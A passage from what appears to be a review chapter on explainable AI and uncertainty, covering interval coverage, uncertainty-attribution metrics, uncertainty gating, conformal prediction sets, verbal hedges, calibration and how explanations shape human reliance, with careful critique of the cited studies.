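Here $a_j$ is the true attribution, and $\ell_{jr}$ and $u_{jr}$ are the ends of the interval. With 500 training sets, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so coverage between about 87% and 93% is consistent with 90%. The interval should also be narrow enough to be useful.

Bias can lower coverage even when the interval has the right width. Many models shrink effects towards zero to avoid overfitting. If this shrinkage moves an attribution by one standard deviation, a 90% interval contains the true value only 74% of the time.

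Averaging coverage over features can hide such a failure. If nine of ten features have no effect and 95% coverage, while the only one that matters has 45% coverage, the average is still 90%. A simulation also contains only the problems its author thought of. Unless it includes a treatment that made asthmatics look safe, the intervals will pass the test even though the asthma error remains.

### Why one metric is not enough

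Most of these tests also apply to uncertainty attributions. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) adapted four of the Co-12 properties, a set of twelve that Nauta and colleagues drew from the literature in 2023. The four are correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. They left out completeness, contrastivity, covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability because these depend on users or the application or are conceptually difficult. They also added conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty in a feature shows up in that feature's attribution.

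The tested uncertainty attribution is the variance of each feature's attribution across sampled networks, which is also how explanation uncertainty is calculated. It can also explain the prediction's uncertainty if the attribution method is deterministic and its attributions add up to the prediction, but even then it leaves out the covariances between the features' attributions.

Schiller and colleagues combined Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect with five attribution methods. They used the Wine Quality data, which have 11 features, and MNIST digits, with 100 test cases in each of five folds. The table shows the wine results with dropout for three of the attribution methods.

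| Metric | Better | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity: how evenly the uncertainty is spread over features | Low | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Repeatability with new seeds, cosine similarity | High | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability with new seeds, rank agreement | High | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Deletion test applied to the variance | Low | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
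| Relative change under input noise | Low | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in a feature's rank after it is given an extreme value | High | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Cosine similarity to a first-order estimate | High | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Rank agreement with a first-order estimate | High | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

SHAP is the most stable under input noise, yet its ranking of the features is essentially random from one seed to the next. Its complexity score suggests that this is because it assigns nearly the same uncertainty to every feature. The score is 99% of $\ln 11\approx2.398$, the maximum for 11 features, which would mean exactly equal uncertainties. This evenness would also explain the cosine similarity of 0.964, because two nearly uniform lists point in almost the same direction whatever their order. It probably comes from SHAP's sampling noise, which adds variance to every feature.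 LIME's values are almost as even but change the most under input noise, so evenness can't be the whole explanation. A few extreme cases also dominate the averages for the input-noise metric.

The deletion test barely detects that SHAP's ranking is almost random, since SHAP scores only 9% worse than integrated gradients. Schiller and colleagues suggest that replacing uncertain features may create new uncertainty.

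Schiller and colleagues also checked the metrics themselves. On the wine data, different attribution methods largely agreed about which cases had good deletion scores (a correlation of 0.82), but on MNIST they barely agreed (0.04). The two kinds of conveyance metric had correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two kinds capture different aspects of conveyance, which may be right, but one of them could also be a poor measure. On MNIST, the rank of altered image patches fell with every method when it should have risen.

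DropConnect agreed almost perfectly with the first-order estimate for the three deterministic methods on the wine data, but this is limited evidence because Schiller and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, where their linear approximation works especially well. Two datasets are too few to rank the methods in general, but the SHAP result alone shows that a single stability score can be very misleading.

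### A catalogue of metrics

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that had introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. VXAI stands for the evaluation of explainable AI, and the review covers metrics that need no human participants. It classifies each group in three ways. One is the kind of explanation it suits: feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), simple surrogate models or text. Another is the property it measures:

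| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short |
| Plausibility | It matches what people expect |
| Coverage | Every case gets an explanation |
| Fidelity | It reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations |
| Consistency | Repeated runs give the same explanation |
| Efficiency | It is quick to compute and widely applicable |

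The third is how far the metric intervenes, on five levels: looking only at the explanation, observing the model, changing the input, changing the model (for example, by randomizing its weights), and requiring a special set-up such as simulated data. Metrics at the first three levels can assess the explanation on a doctor's screen. Metrics at the last two assess the method in general, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the explanation for a particular patient is sound.

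Fidelity has the most metrics, with 18 groups that measure it directly, but researchers do not agree on how to quantify it. Few explanation metrics have a clear threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several metrics and comparing them with random baselines, and they consider fidelity the most important property when in doubt. They did not test how the metrics behave in practice.

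The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known answer. Some of these answers are features that people marked as important, and comparing against them can penalise a faithful explanation of a bad model. A doctor would mark asthma as a reason for higher risk, so an explanation that correctly showed the pneumonia model's error would score lower. None of the 41 groups is named for interval coverage, and the scheme uses "coverage" in a sense unrelated to intervals. The review excludes confidence as a property because it treats a displayed confidence score as another explanation, which needs its own tests.

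### When to withhold an explanation

Running all these tests for every patient would take too long, so some researchers use epistemic uncertainty to predict which explanations will be unreliable. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) propose withholding an explanation or switching to a more thorough method when that uncertainty is above a threshold.

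Their broadest evidence comes from adding increasing amounts of noise to the inputs. As average uncertainty rose, average stability usually fell, and for plant images the rank correlation across noise levels was −1.0. But any two quantities that respond steadily to noise would show the same pattern, so this doesn't establish that uncertainty can identify the patients with bad explanations.

Before adding noise, a better test split the cases into three groups by how uncertain a random forest was about each one. On the Wine Quality, Dry Bean and Rice datasets, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group.

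Mikriukov and colleagues then pooled cases with different amounts of noise. They called an explanation stable if its Kendall correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.7. This correlation is the share of feature pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The percentages below are derived from the precision and recall they report.

| Dataset | Stable overall | Withhold 10%: stable among shown | Withhold 10%: stable among withheld | Withhold 50%: stable among shown | Withhold 50%: stable among withheld |
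|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 64% | 65% | 62% | 74% | 55% |
| Dry Bean | 81% | 89% | 11% | over 99% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 94% | 33% | 100% | 75% |

For the beans, withholding 10% of explanations removes mostly unstable ones. For the wines, it is hardly better than withholding 10% at random. When half are withheld, nearly all the explanations still shown for beans and rice are stable, but so are most of those withheld. The threshold therefore has to be chosen by testing on each dataset. Uncertainty varied much less between cases in the wine data, and such low variation may be an early sign that withholding explanations will work poorly.

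The result also depends on the explanation method. With a neural network and LIME, withholding 70% of the explanations for the wine dataset lowered the average stability of the rest from 0.747 to 0.722. On the beans and rice datasets, average stability rose by about 0.08.

It is also unclear how much of this signal is epistemic. Mikriukov and colleagues measure a random forest's uncertainty as the variance of its trees' predictions. If every tree predicts 0 or 1, this variance equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the forest's predicted probability, so it contains no information beyond the prediction. Their trees could be up to 15 levels deep, so many of the trees' predictions were probably close to 0 or 1. A comparison with a rule based only on the predicted probability would show whether the variance adds information. Such a rule would also have limits, since Hwang and colleagues found that explanations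 can vary even for confident predictions.

Mikriukov and colleagues also claim that explanations are less faithful for uncertain cases, because removing the top features changed those predictions less. But a perfectly accurate explanation would give the same result if its attributions were small. For example, if removing a feature changes one prediction by 2 and another by 0.2, attributions of 2 and 0.2 are equally faithful. The test should have compared the top features with random features from the same cases. More convincingly, in a second test they added pure noise features and retrained the models, and SHAP attributed more to the noise in uncertain cases.

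The rule saves computation when the explanation method is slow. If estimating uncertainty takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $n$, and the rule withholds a share $\nu$ of explanations, it needs $m/n+(1-\nu)$ times as much computation as explaining every prediction. With 50 dropout runs, 5,000 LIME perturbations and half the explanations withheld, this ratio is 0.51. For fast methods such as TreeSHAP, Mikriukov and colleagues say the rule may not be worth the added complexity.

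Zhu and colleagues use both kinds of uncertainty to decide what to show:

| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | No explanation, but a statement that the model lacks training data for such cases |
| Low | High | A counterfactual |
| Low | Low | Feature attributions |

They reason that where the classes overlap, attributions are less stable but a case of the other class is usually close by. On ten small datasets, SHAP explanations tended to be less stable when aleatoric uncertainty was high, with some exceptions. After they removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation for one estimate on the wine data rose from −0.31 to 0.52, but the correlation for an ensemble's estimate on the Iris data fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

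The evidence for counterfactuals is weaker. Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training case from another class as the counterfactual. The uncertainty estimate with the strongest correlations, from −0.45 to −0.89, also depends on the classes of nearby training cases, so the relationship comes partly from how the two are defined. A nearby counterfactual may also stop being valid after the model is retrained.

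The evidence offered for the rule to withhold explanations is a set of curves showing how many explanations each threshold would remove, plus a few examples. In one example, a piece of glass was far from all the training data on the two features that SHAP ranked highest for it. This example is persuasive, but it cannot show how many good explanations the rule would discard.

### What people lose on the hardest cases

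Doctors often most need help with the cases that have the least data, and these cases may come mainly from one group of people. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition, and a rule withholds 100 explanations, including 40 for these patients. Then 80% of patients with the condition get no explanation, compared with 6% of the others. A rejected loan applicant with an unusual work history could lose their only information about what to change. Anyone who adopts such a rule should report how often it withholds explanations from each group.

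Withholding an explanation also leaves the doctor with only the prediction. If the model lacks data for a patient, the risk score is probably unreliable too, and removing the reasons may take away the doctor's only chance to notice a mistake. The team found the asthma error because they could read a strange rule. If epistemic uncertainty had been high for asthmatics and the system had withheld uncertain explanations, the doctor would have seen the low score without the entry that made it suspicious.

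The case for withholding unstable explanations depends on people trusting them too much, since an ideal reader could ignore them. Establishing that people do this requires experiments with human participants, which neither Zhu and colleagues nor Mikriukov and colleagues ran.

One less drastic option is to switch to a more thorough method, which would keep an explanation for everyone, although Mikriukov and colleagues did not test this. More computation cannot resolve a disagreement between models. When the models disagree, the display could instead drop the ranking and show only the features whose sign nearly all of them share. If there are none, it could show a message to that effect, along with what makes the patient unusual and a test or specialist that could supply the missing information. Developers looking for faults should still have access to the withheld explanations, because these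 may show where the model needs more data.

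## Show people confidence values or prediction sets

A display can show how uncertain a prediction is without explaining it. The usual formats are a probability, a verbal hedge, an interval and a prediction set, and each tends to lead people to decide in a different way. The examples are invented.

| Format | Example | Decision rule it invites | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Pneumonia: 55%" | Treat if the probability is above a threshold | Anything the doctor knows and the model doesn't |
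| Verbal hedge | "Probably pneumonia, but I'm not sure" | Accept the answer or check it first | How large the doubt is |
| Interval | "Risk of death: 5% to 30%" | Act if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, otherwise look for more information | Which values in the interval are more likely |
| Prediction set | "Pneumonia or bronchitis" | Choose the action with the best worst case in the set | How likely each answer is |

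An interval for a numerical outcome works more like a prediction set. If the model predicts a hospital stay of three to nine days, a cautious ward manager plans for nine. The experiments below test probabilities, hedges and sets, not intervals.

Any of these displays can change how often people accept the system's answers (overall trust) and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The person chooses correctly in 74 cases, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones. A warning that lowers both acceptance rates to 70% reduces the number of correct choices to 62. A warning that lowers only the acceptance of wrong answers, to 50%, raises it to 82. Researchers therefore need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

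### What to do with a prediction set

In the earlier conformal example, the model gave pneumonia a probability of 55%, bronchitis 30% and heart failure 15%, and the 90% prediction set contained only the first two. Suppose the doctor has three options with these invented losses:

| | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home with advice | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Send home with antibiotics | 2 | 1 | 30 |
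| Admit | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A cautious doctor can find the worst loss for each action within the set and choose the action with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 10 for advice, 2 for antibiotics and 4 for admission, so the doctor would choose antibiotics. Hullman and colleagues report a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this rule is best for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the lowest limit on their loss that holds with that coverage.

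However, the rule is cautious only about the answers in the set. If the three probabilities are calibrated, a doctor who saw them would admit the patient, because the expected loss is 3.3 for admission and 5.9 for antibiotics. The set omits heart failure because the method ranks diagnoses by probability without accounting for the harm of missing them.

The rule can also be too cautious. Suppose a set with higher coverage included pneumonia at 60%, bronchitis at 38% and heart failure at 2%. The rule would admit the patient, although antibiotics would have a lower expected loss (2.2, against 3.4 for admission).

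A prediction set doesn't give the probability of each answer, so there is no single correct way to use it to minimize expected loss. For example, if a set with 90% coverage contains pneumonia and bronchitis, a doctor who considers the two equally likely would prescribe antibiotics, while one who gives heart failure a 10% chance and splits the rest equally would admit the patient. Both doctors are guessing at the probabilities, because the 90% is only an average over patients.

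Hullman and colleagues describe several other strategies for using prediction sets. In an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues, some people chose an answer first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others used the set to narrow down the options. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues described using sets to rule out critical conditions that would make a treatment risky. That use is dangerous if the set can leave out heart failure when its predicted probability is 15%.

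### A randomised trial of prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 people. Participants had to name objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in Reddit comments, or say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each participant got no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set. Each combination of task and display had 50 participants.

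The researchers set the conformal method's error rate to match that of the three-answer lists, so that a difference in coverage would not explain the results. Participants saw the coverage, but not the probabilities or which answer the model ranked highest.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
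| Coverage of the three-answer lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy gain from sets over lists, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy gain from sets over no help, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

All six gains were statistically significant. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists. The sets made people significantly faster only on the names task.

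This is good evidence that conformal sets are more useful than lists of a fixed length, but it is less clear why. Conformal sets are smaller on average, and people can also see from their size how uncertain the model is. They helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up with another 50 people, the researchers used larger sets for the emotions task, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Accuracy for a given set size was about the same as before, but fewer sets had only one answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing wrong options in easy cases rather than from people taking more care when a set is large.

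The trial also doesn't show that sets are better than probabilities, because no group saw probabilities. On the emotions and names tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people who used sets. They could have done better by copying it, but the display identified it only when the set contained a single answer.

People chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the stated coverages of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets may better convey when to trust them. But people could match the coverage overall without knowing which sets were wrong. For example, if they ignored 8% of the emotion sets at random, they would reject a set containing the right answer in about 7% of cases and choose from a set without it in another 7%.

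For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people shown prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help. In an earlier experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. That restriction stops people from rejecting a set that contains the right answer, but it would also stop a doctor who recognised heart failure from choosing it if the set left it out.

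Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage may matter less to decision makers than low losses or a useful set size. Researchers usually fix the coverage and then try to make the sets useful, but Hullman and colleagues suggest considering the reverse, requiring a minimum level of usefulness and then maximising coverage. A hospital might, for example, insist on including any dangerous condition above a low probability and accept larger sets. Cresswell's trial can't settle this question because it counted every wrong answer equally. Hullman and colleagues also warn against assuming that the best coverage level in one experiment will suit other people or decisions.

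### Verbal hedges

A hedge can help people reject wrong answers if it appears in the appropriate cases. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks one that seems to match. They asked 210 people to judge recorded moves, about 36% of which were correct.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
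|---|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

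The hedges in the third row helped people tell right moves from wrong ones, and they then did about as well as people who could see the board. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real system could do.

In the fourth row, the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges. People accepted fewer right moves than with descriptions alone, and the difference between the two acceptance rates was smaller, but neither change was statistically significant. This is probably because the hedges contained almost no information. About 69% of hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged.

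These acceptance rates imply that people judged about 43% of moves correctly with the original message, 54% with the model's own hedges and 67% with the accurate ones. Rejecting every move would have been correct 64% of the time, so even with accurate hedges people did only slightly better than that. The experiment suggests that developers can check a model's hedges without participants by comparing its error rates on hedged and unhedged answers, and leave the hedges out if the rates are similar. It doesn't show that a model's own hedges always fail.

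### Calibrated confidence may not change what people do

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans, first alone and then with a predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw one of five versions of the predictions, with 30 people per version for rain and 35 for loans.

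Calibrating the model made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed its predictions, but the original model was already fairly well calibrated. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both to less than 1. With so few people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

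Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction from prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risky choices. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, the value they used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. Their correction approximately reverses this function, so the display shows about 94% when the calibrated probability is 80% and about 13% when it is 20%.

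With both calibration and this correction, people's actions correlated significantly more strongly with the predictions than in any other version, except a loan version that applied the correction without calibration. However, people's stated trust didn't differ significantly between any versions except the one with random outcomes. Stated trust may therefore be a poor measure of how people use a model.

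A higher correlation shows that people relied on the model more, not necessarily that they made better decisions. More reliance is harmful when the model is wrong. The correction is also risky for professionals who use numerical thresholds. A doctor who applied the 2% treatment threshold for heart attack patients directly to the corrected display would leave patients untreated until their calibrated risk was nearly 6%.

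In earlier work, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overstating an AI system's confidence could make people more accurate. A simple explanation is that exaggeration raises overall trust, which can help people who follow a good system too rarely, even if they become no better at spotting its errors. The same exaggeration would make people less accurate if the system were worse or if they already followed it too often.

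### Learning to reinterpret confidence

People can partly correct for misleading confidence if they get enough feedback. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people each completed 50 trials in which they judged whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence. The system was right half the time, and participants found out after every trial whether their judgement was correct.

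| Stated confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more or less trusting. Those shown overstated confidence initially accepted 62% of wrong answers, but by the end accepted 19% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones. Reversed confidence was much harder for participants. In that group, 44% still had an accuracy of 60% or lower in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

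Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model that separates the two effects. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $v$ is the chance that the person gives the system of being right, then:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the stated confidence. When confidence was overstated, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and $w$ rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. A stated 60% therefore felt like a chance of about 70% at first and about 32% by the end.

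These results don't mean that designers can neglect calibration. None of the four groups saw calibrated confidence, so the experiment can't show how much time calibration would save. Even in the standard group, the distributions Li and Steyvers used imply that the system was right about 96% of the time when it reported 60% confidence. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because an ideal observer could reach 97% accuracy from the confidence alone.

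Doctors rarely get such clear and immediate feedback, and some of the feedback they do get, such as the survival of asthmatic patients in intensive care, may mislead them.

### Combining the number with one's own knowledge

Participants in Li and Steyvers' visual task had no knowledge of their own to draw on, because both colours had the same number of dots. Most decision makers have some knowledge of their own, and it affects how much a confidence score can help them. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. The participants struggled with the same cases as the system, so they had no better answers when its confidence was low.

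When people do know something extra, even a perfectly calibrated score can lead them to the wrong action. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for a broad class of decisions. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

| Model's score | Doctor's first impression | Patients | With the disease | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
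| 20% | Not worried | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 20% | Worried | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 40% | Not worried | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 40% | Worried | 80 | 32 | 40% |

The score is calibrated, since 20 of the 100 patients with a score of 20% have the disease, as do 40 of the 100 with a score of 40%. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 48% of the patients who worry the doctor have the disease, compared with 12% of the others. But a worried doctor should be more concerned when the score is 20% than when it is 40%. This could happen if a high score and the doctor's worry often come from the same symptom, while a doctor who worries despite a low score has noticed information that the model lacks.

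If waiting is worth 0.5, the best policy is to biopsy only the patients who worry the doctor and have a score of 20%. Across all 200 patients, this is worth 6 more than waiting with everyone. Few doctors would discover this policy, because it means ordering a biopsy at 20% but not at 40%. If they biopsy the patients who worry them at both scores, the result is worth 2 less than waiting with everyone.

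Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the chance of the outcome never falls when the score and the person's own confidence both stay the same or rise. For a score $a$ and a person's confidence $h$, the largest violation is:

$$\text{MAE}=\max_{h\le h',\;a\le a'}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid a,h)-P(Y=1\mid a',h')\bigr]$$

In the table it is $0.80-0.40=0.40$. They prove that with perfect alignment, a best overall policy exists that never becomes less willing to act as either judgement rises. If alignment holds only within a tolerance of $\alpha$, such a policy can lose at most a fixed multiple of $\alpha$. In the biopsy example the multiple is 1.25, so a tolerance of 0.1 limits the loss to 0.125. This bound is loose, because the whole confidence score was worth only 0.10 in the earlier biopsy example.

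One way to align a score is to recalibrate it separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the display would then show 5%, 80%, 40% and 40%. The system has to record the doctor's impression before showing the score, and it needs enough past cases at each confidence level. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also makes it possible to learn the best policy more efficiently.

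Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game played by 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI system's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups of about 100 people used the same calibrated AI system, but the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. The largest alignment violation was 0.06, 0.10 or 0.20, depending on the group.

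When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. This comparison is hard to interpret because the groups also saw different cards, so their first guesses were wrong in different situations. The researchers accounted for whether the first guess was right, but that doesn't make the situations equivalent. They also found that the best achievable results differed very little between the groups, so that difference can't explain a gap of this size.

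In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group but with recalibrated confidence, which cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. The rate of best final guesses rose by only about 2 points whether the first guess was right or wrong, with strong evidence for the rise when it was right and weak evidence when it was wrong. Any improvement therefore came from better use of the system's answers, since a change in overall trust would tend to help in one case and harm in the other.

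Recalibration also requires records of the right outcome. Recalibrating on the pneumonia records would teach the system to discount a doctor's worry about an asthmatic patient, even though that worry is justified if the patient goes home.

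## Show people explanations that carry uncertainty

Explanations with error bars take more effort to read, so a practitioner should know how much ordinary explanations help before adding error bars.

### Ordinary explanations add little on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The effect size was Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation between people, with a correction for small samples.

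People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g=-0.23$, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations and confidence values made no significant difference to either result:

| Display | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
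| Explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No confidence value | 269 | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |
| Confidence value | 101 | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations and confidence values. The table is not strong enough evidence for this. If the first two estimates in the last column were independent, the interval for their difference would be about −0.31 to 0.23, so explanations could still help or harm by a fair amount. The comparison also mixes different tasks, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others.

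Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone ($g=-0.35$). Unlike in their earlier analysis, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation ($p=0.002$).

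That link is weak evidence that explanations improve judgement, because people can also gain by following a strong system more often. The team reports no matching link for the comparison with the better of the two, calls the analysis exploratory, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Experiments that randomly assign the explanation are more informative.

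### Confidence can rise while accuracy stays flat

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 people each solved up to 16 visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the influential parts of the image.

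| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation did not change accuracy significantly ($p=0.960$), but confidence rose ($p=0.010$). Some of that rise may have come from another chance to think, because no group took a third look without an explanation. The sample is also small. Still, anyone who judged these explanations by people's confidence would have called them a success.

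Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments in which each person saw only one kind of display. In one, 100 people each attempted ten visual puzzles. In the other, 80 people each answered ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Twenty people saw each display, and the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten. "Corrected" means people chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

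| Task and display | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

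On the visual puzzles, the displays that included the AI's answer did not differ significantly from one another, and people who saw probabilities did about as well as if they had copied the AI. On the logic questions, language-model explanations clearly beat every other display. They may have helped more there because readers can check a verbal argument against the question step by step, which is harder to do with a text about a visual pattern. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 those for the logic questions, so better explanations could account for part of the difference. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections on the logic task, so one is probably a copying error.

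These results depend on the AI being wrong so often. If it is right with frequency $q$, and people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and correct a share $r$ of its wrong ones, then:

$$\text{accuracy}=qa+(1-q)r,\qquad\text{which exceeds } q \text{ only if}\quad q<\frac{r}{r+1-a}$$

For the best display on the logic questions, this limit is $0.475/(0.475+0.108)\approx0.81$. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would score 85%, less than the 90% they would get by copying the AI. People may well behave differently with a more accurate system, but a display that works with a 60% accurate model needs to be tested again before anyone uses it with a 90% accurate one.

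### Give arguments against the answer as well as for it

A fluent explanation can make people accept a wrong answer, especially one they cannot check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

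False trust is the share of answers people judged right that were actually wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 43.6% |
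| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

In their figures, Palod and colleagues report the highest rate of false trust in the answer-only group, although they write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more.

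They also conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the full reasoning trace did equally well. In both cases, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differed by 21 percentage points. The arguments for and against stand out because people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with the answer alone. That could matter when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. However, each acceptance rate is based on fewer than 100 judgements and has a standard error of about 5 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

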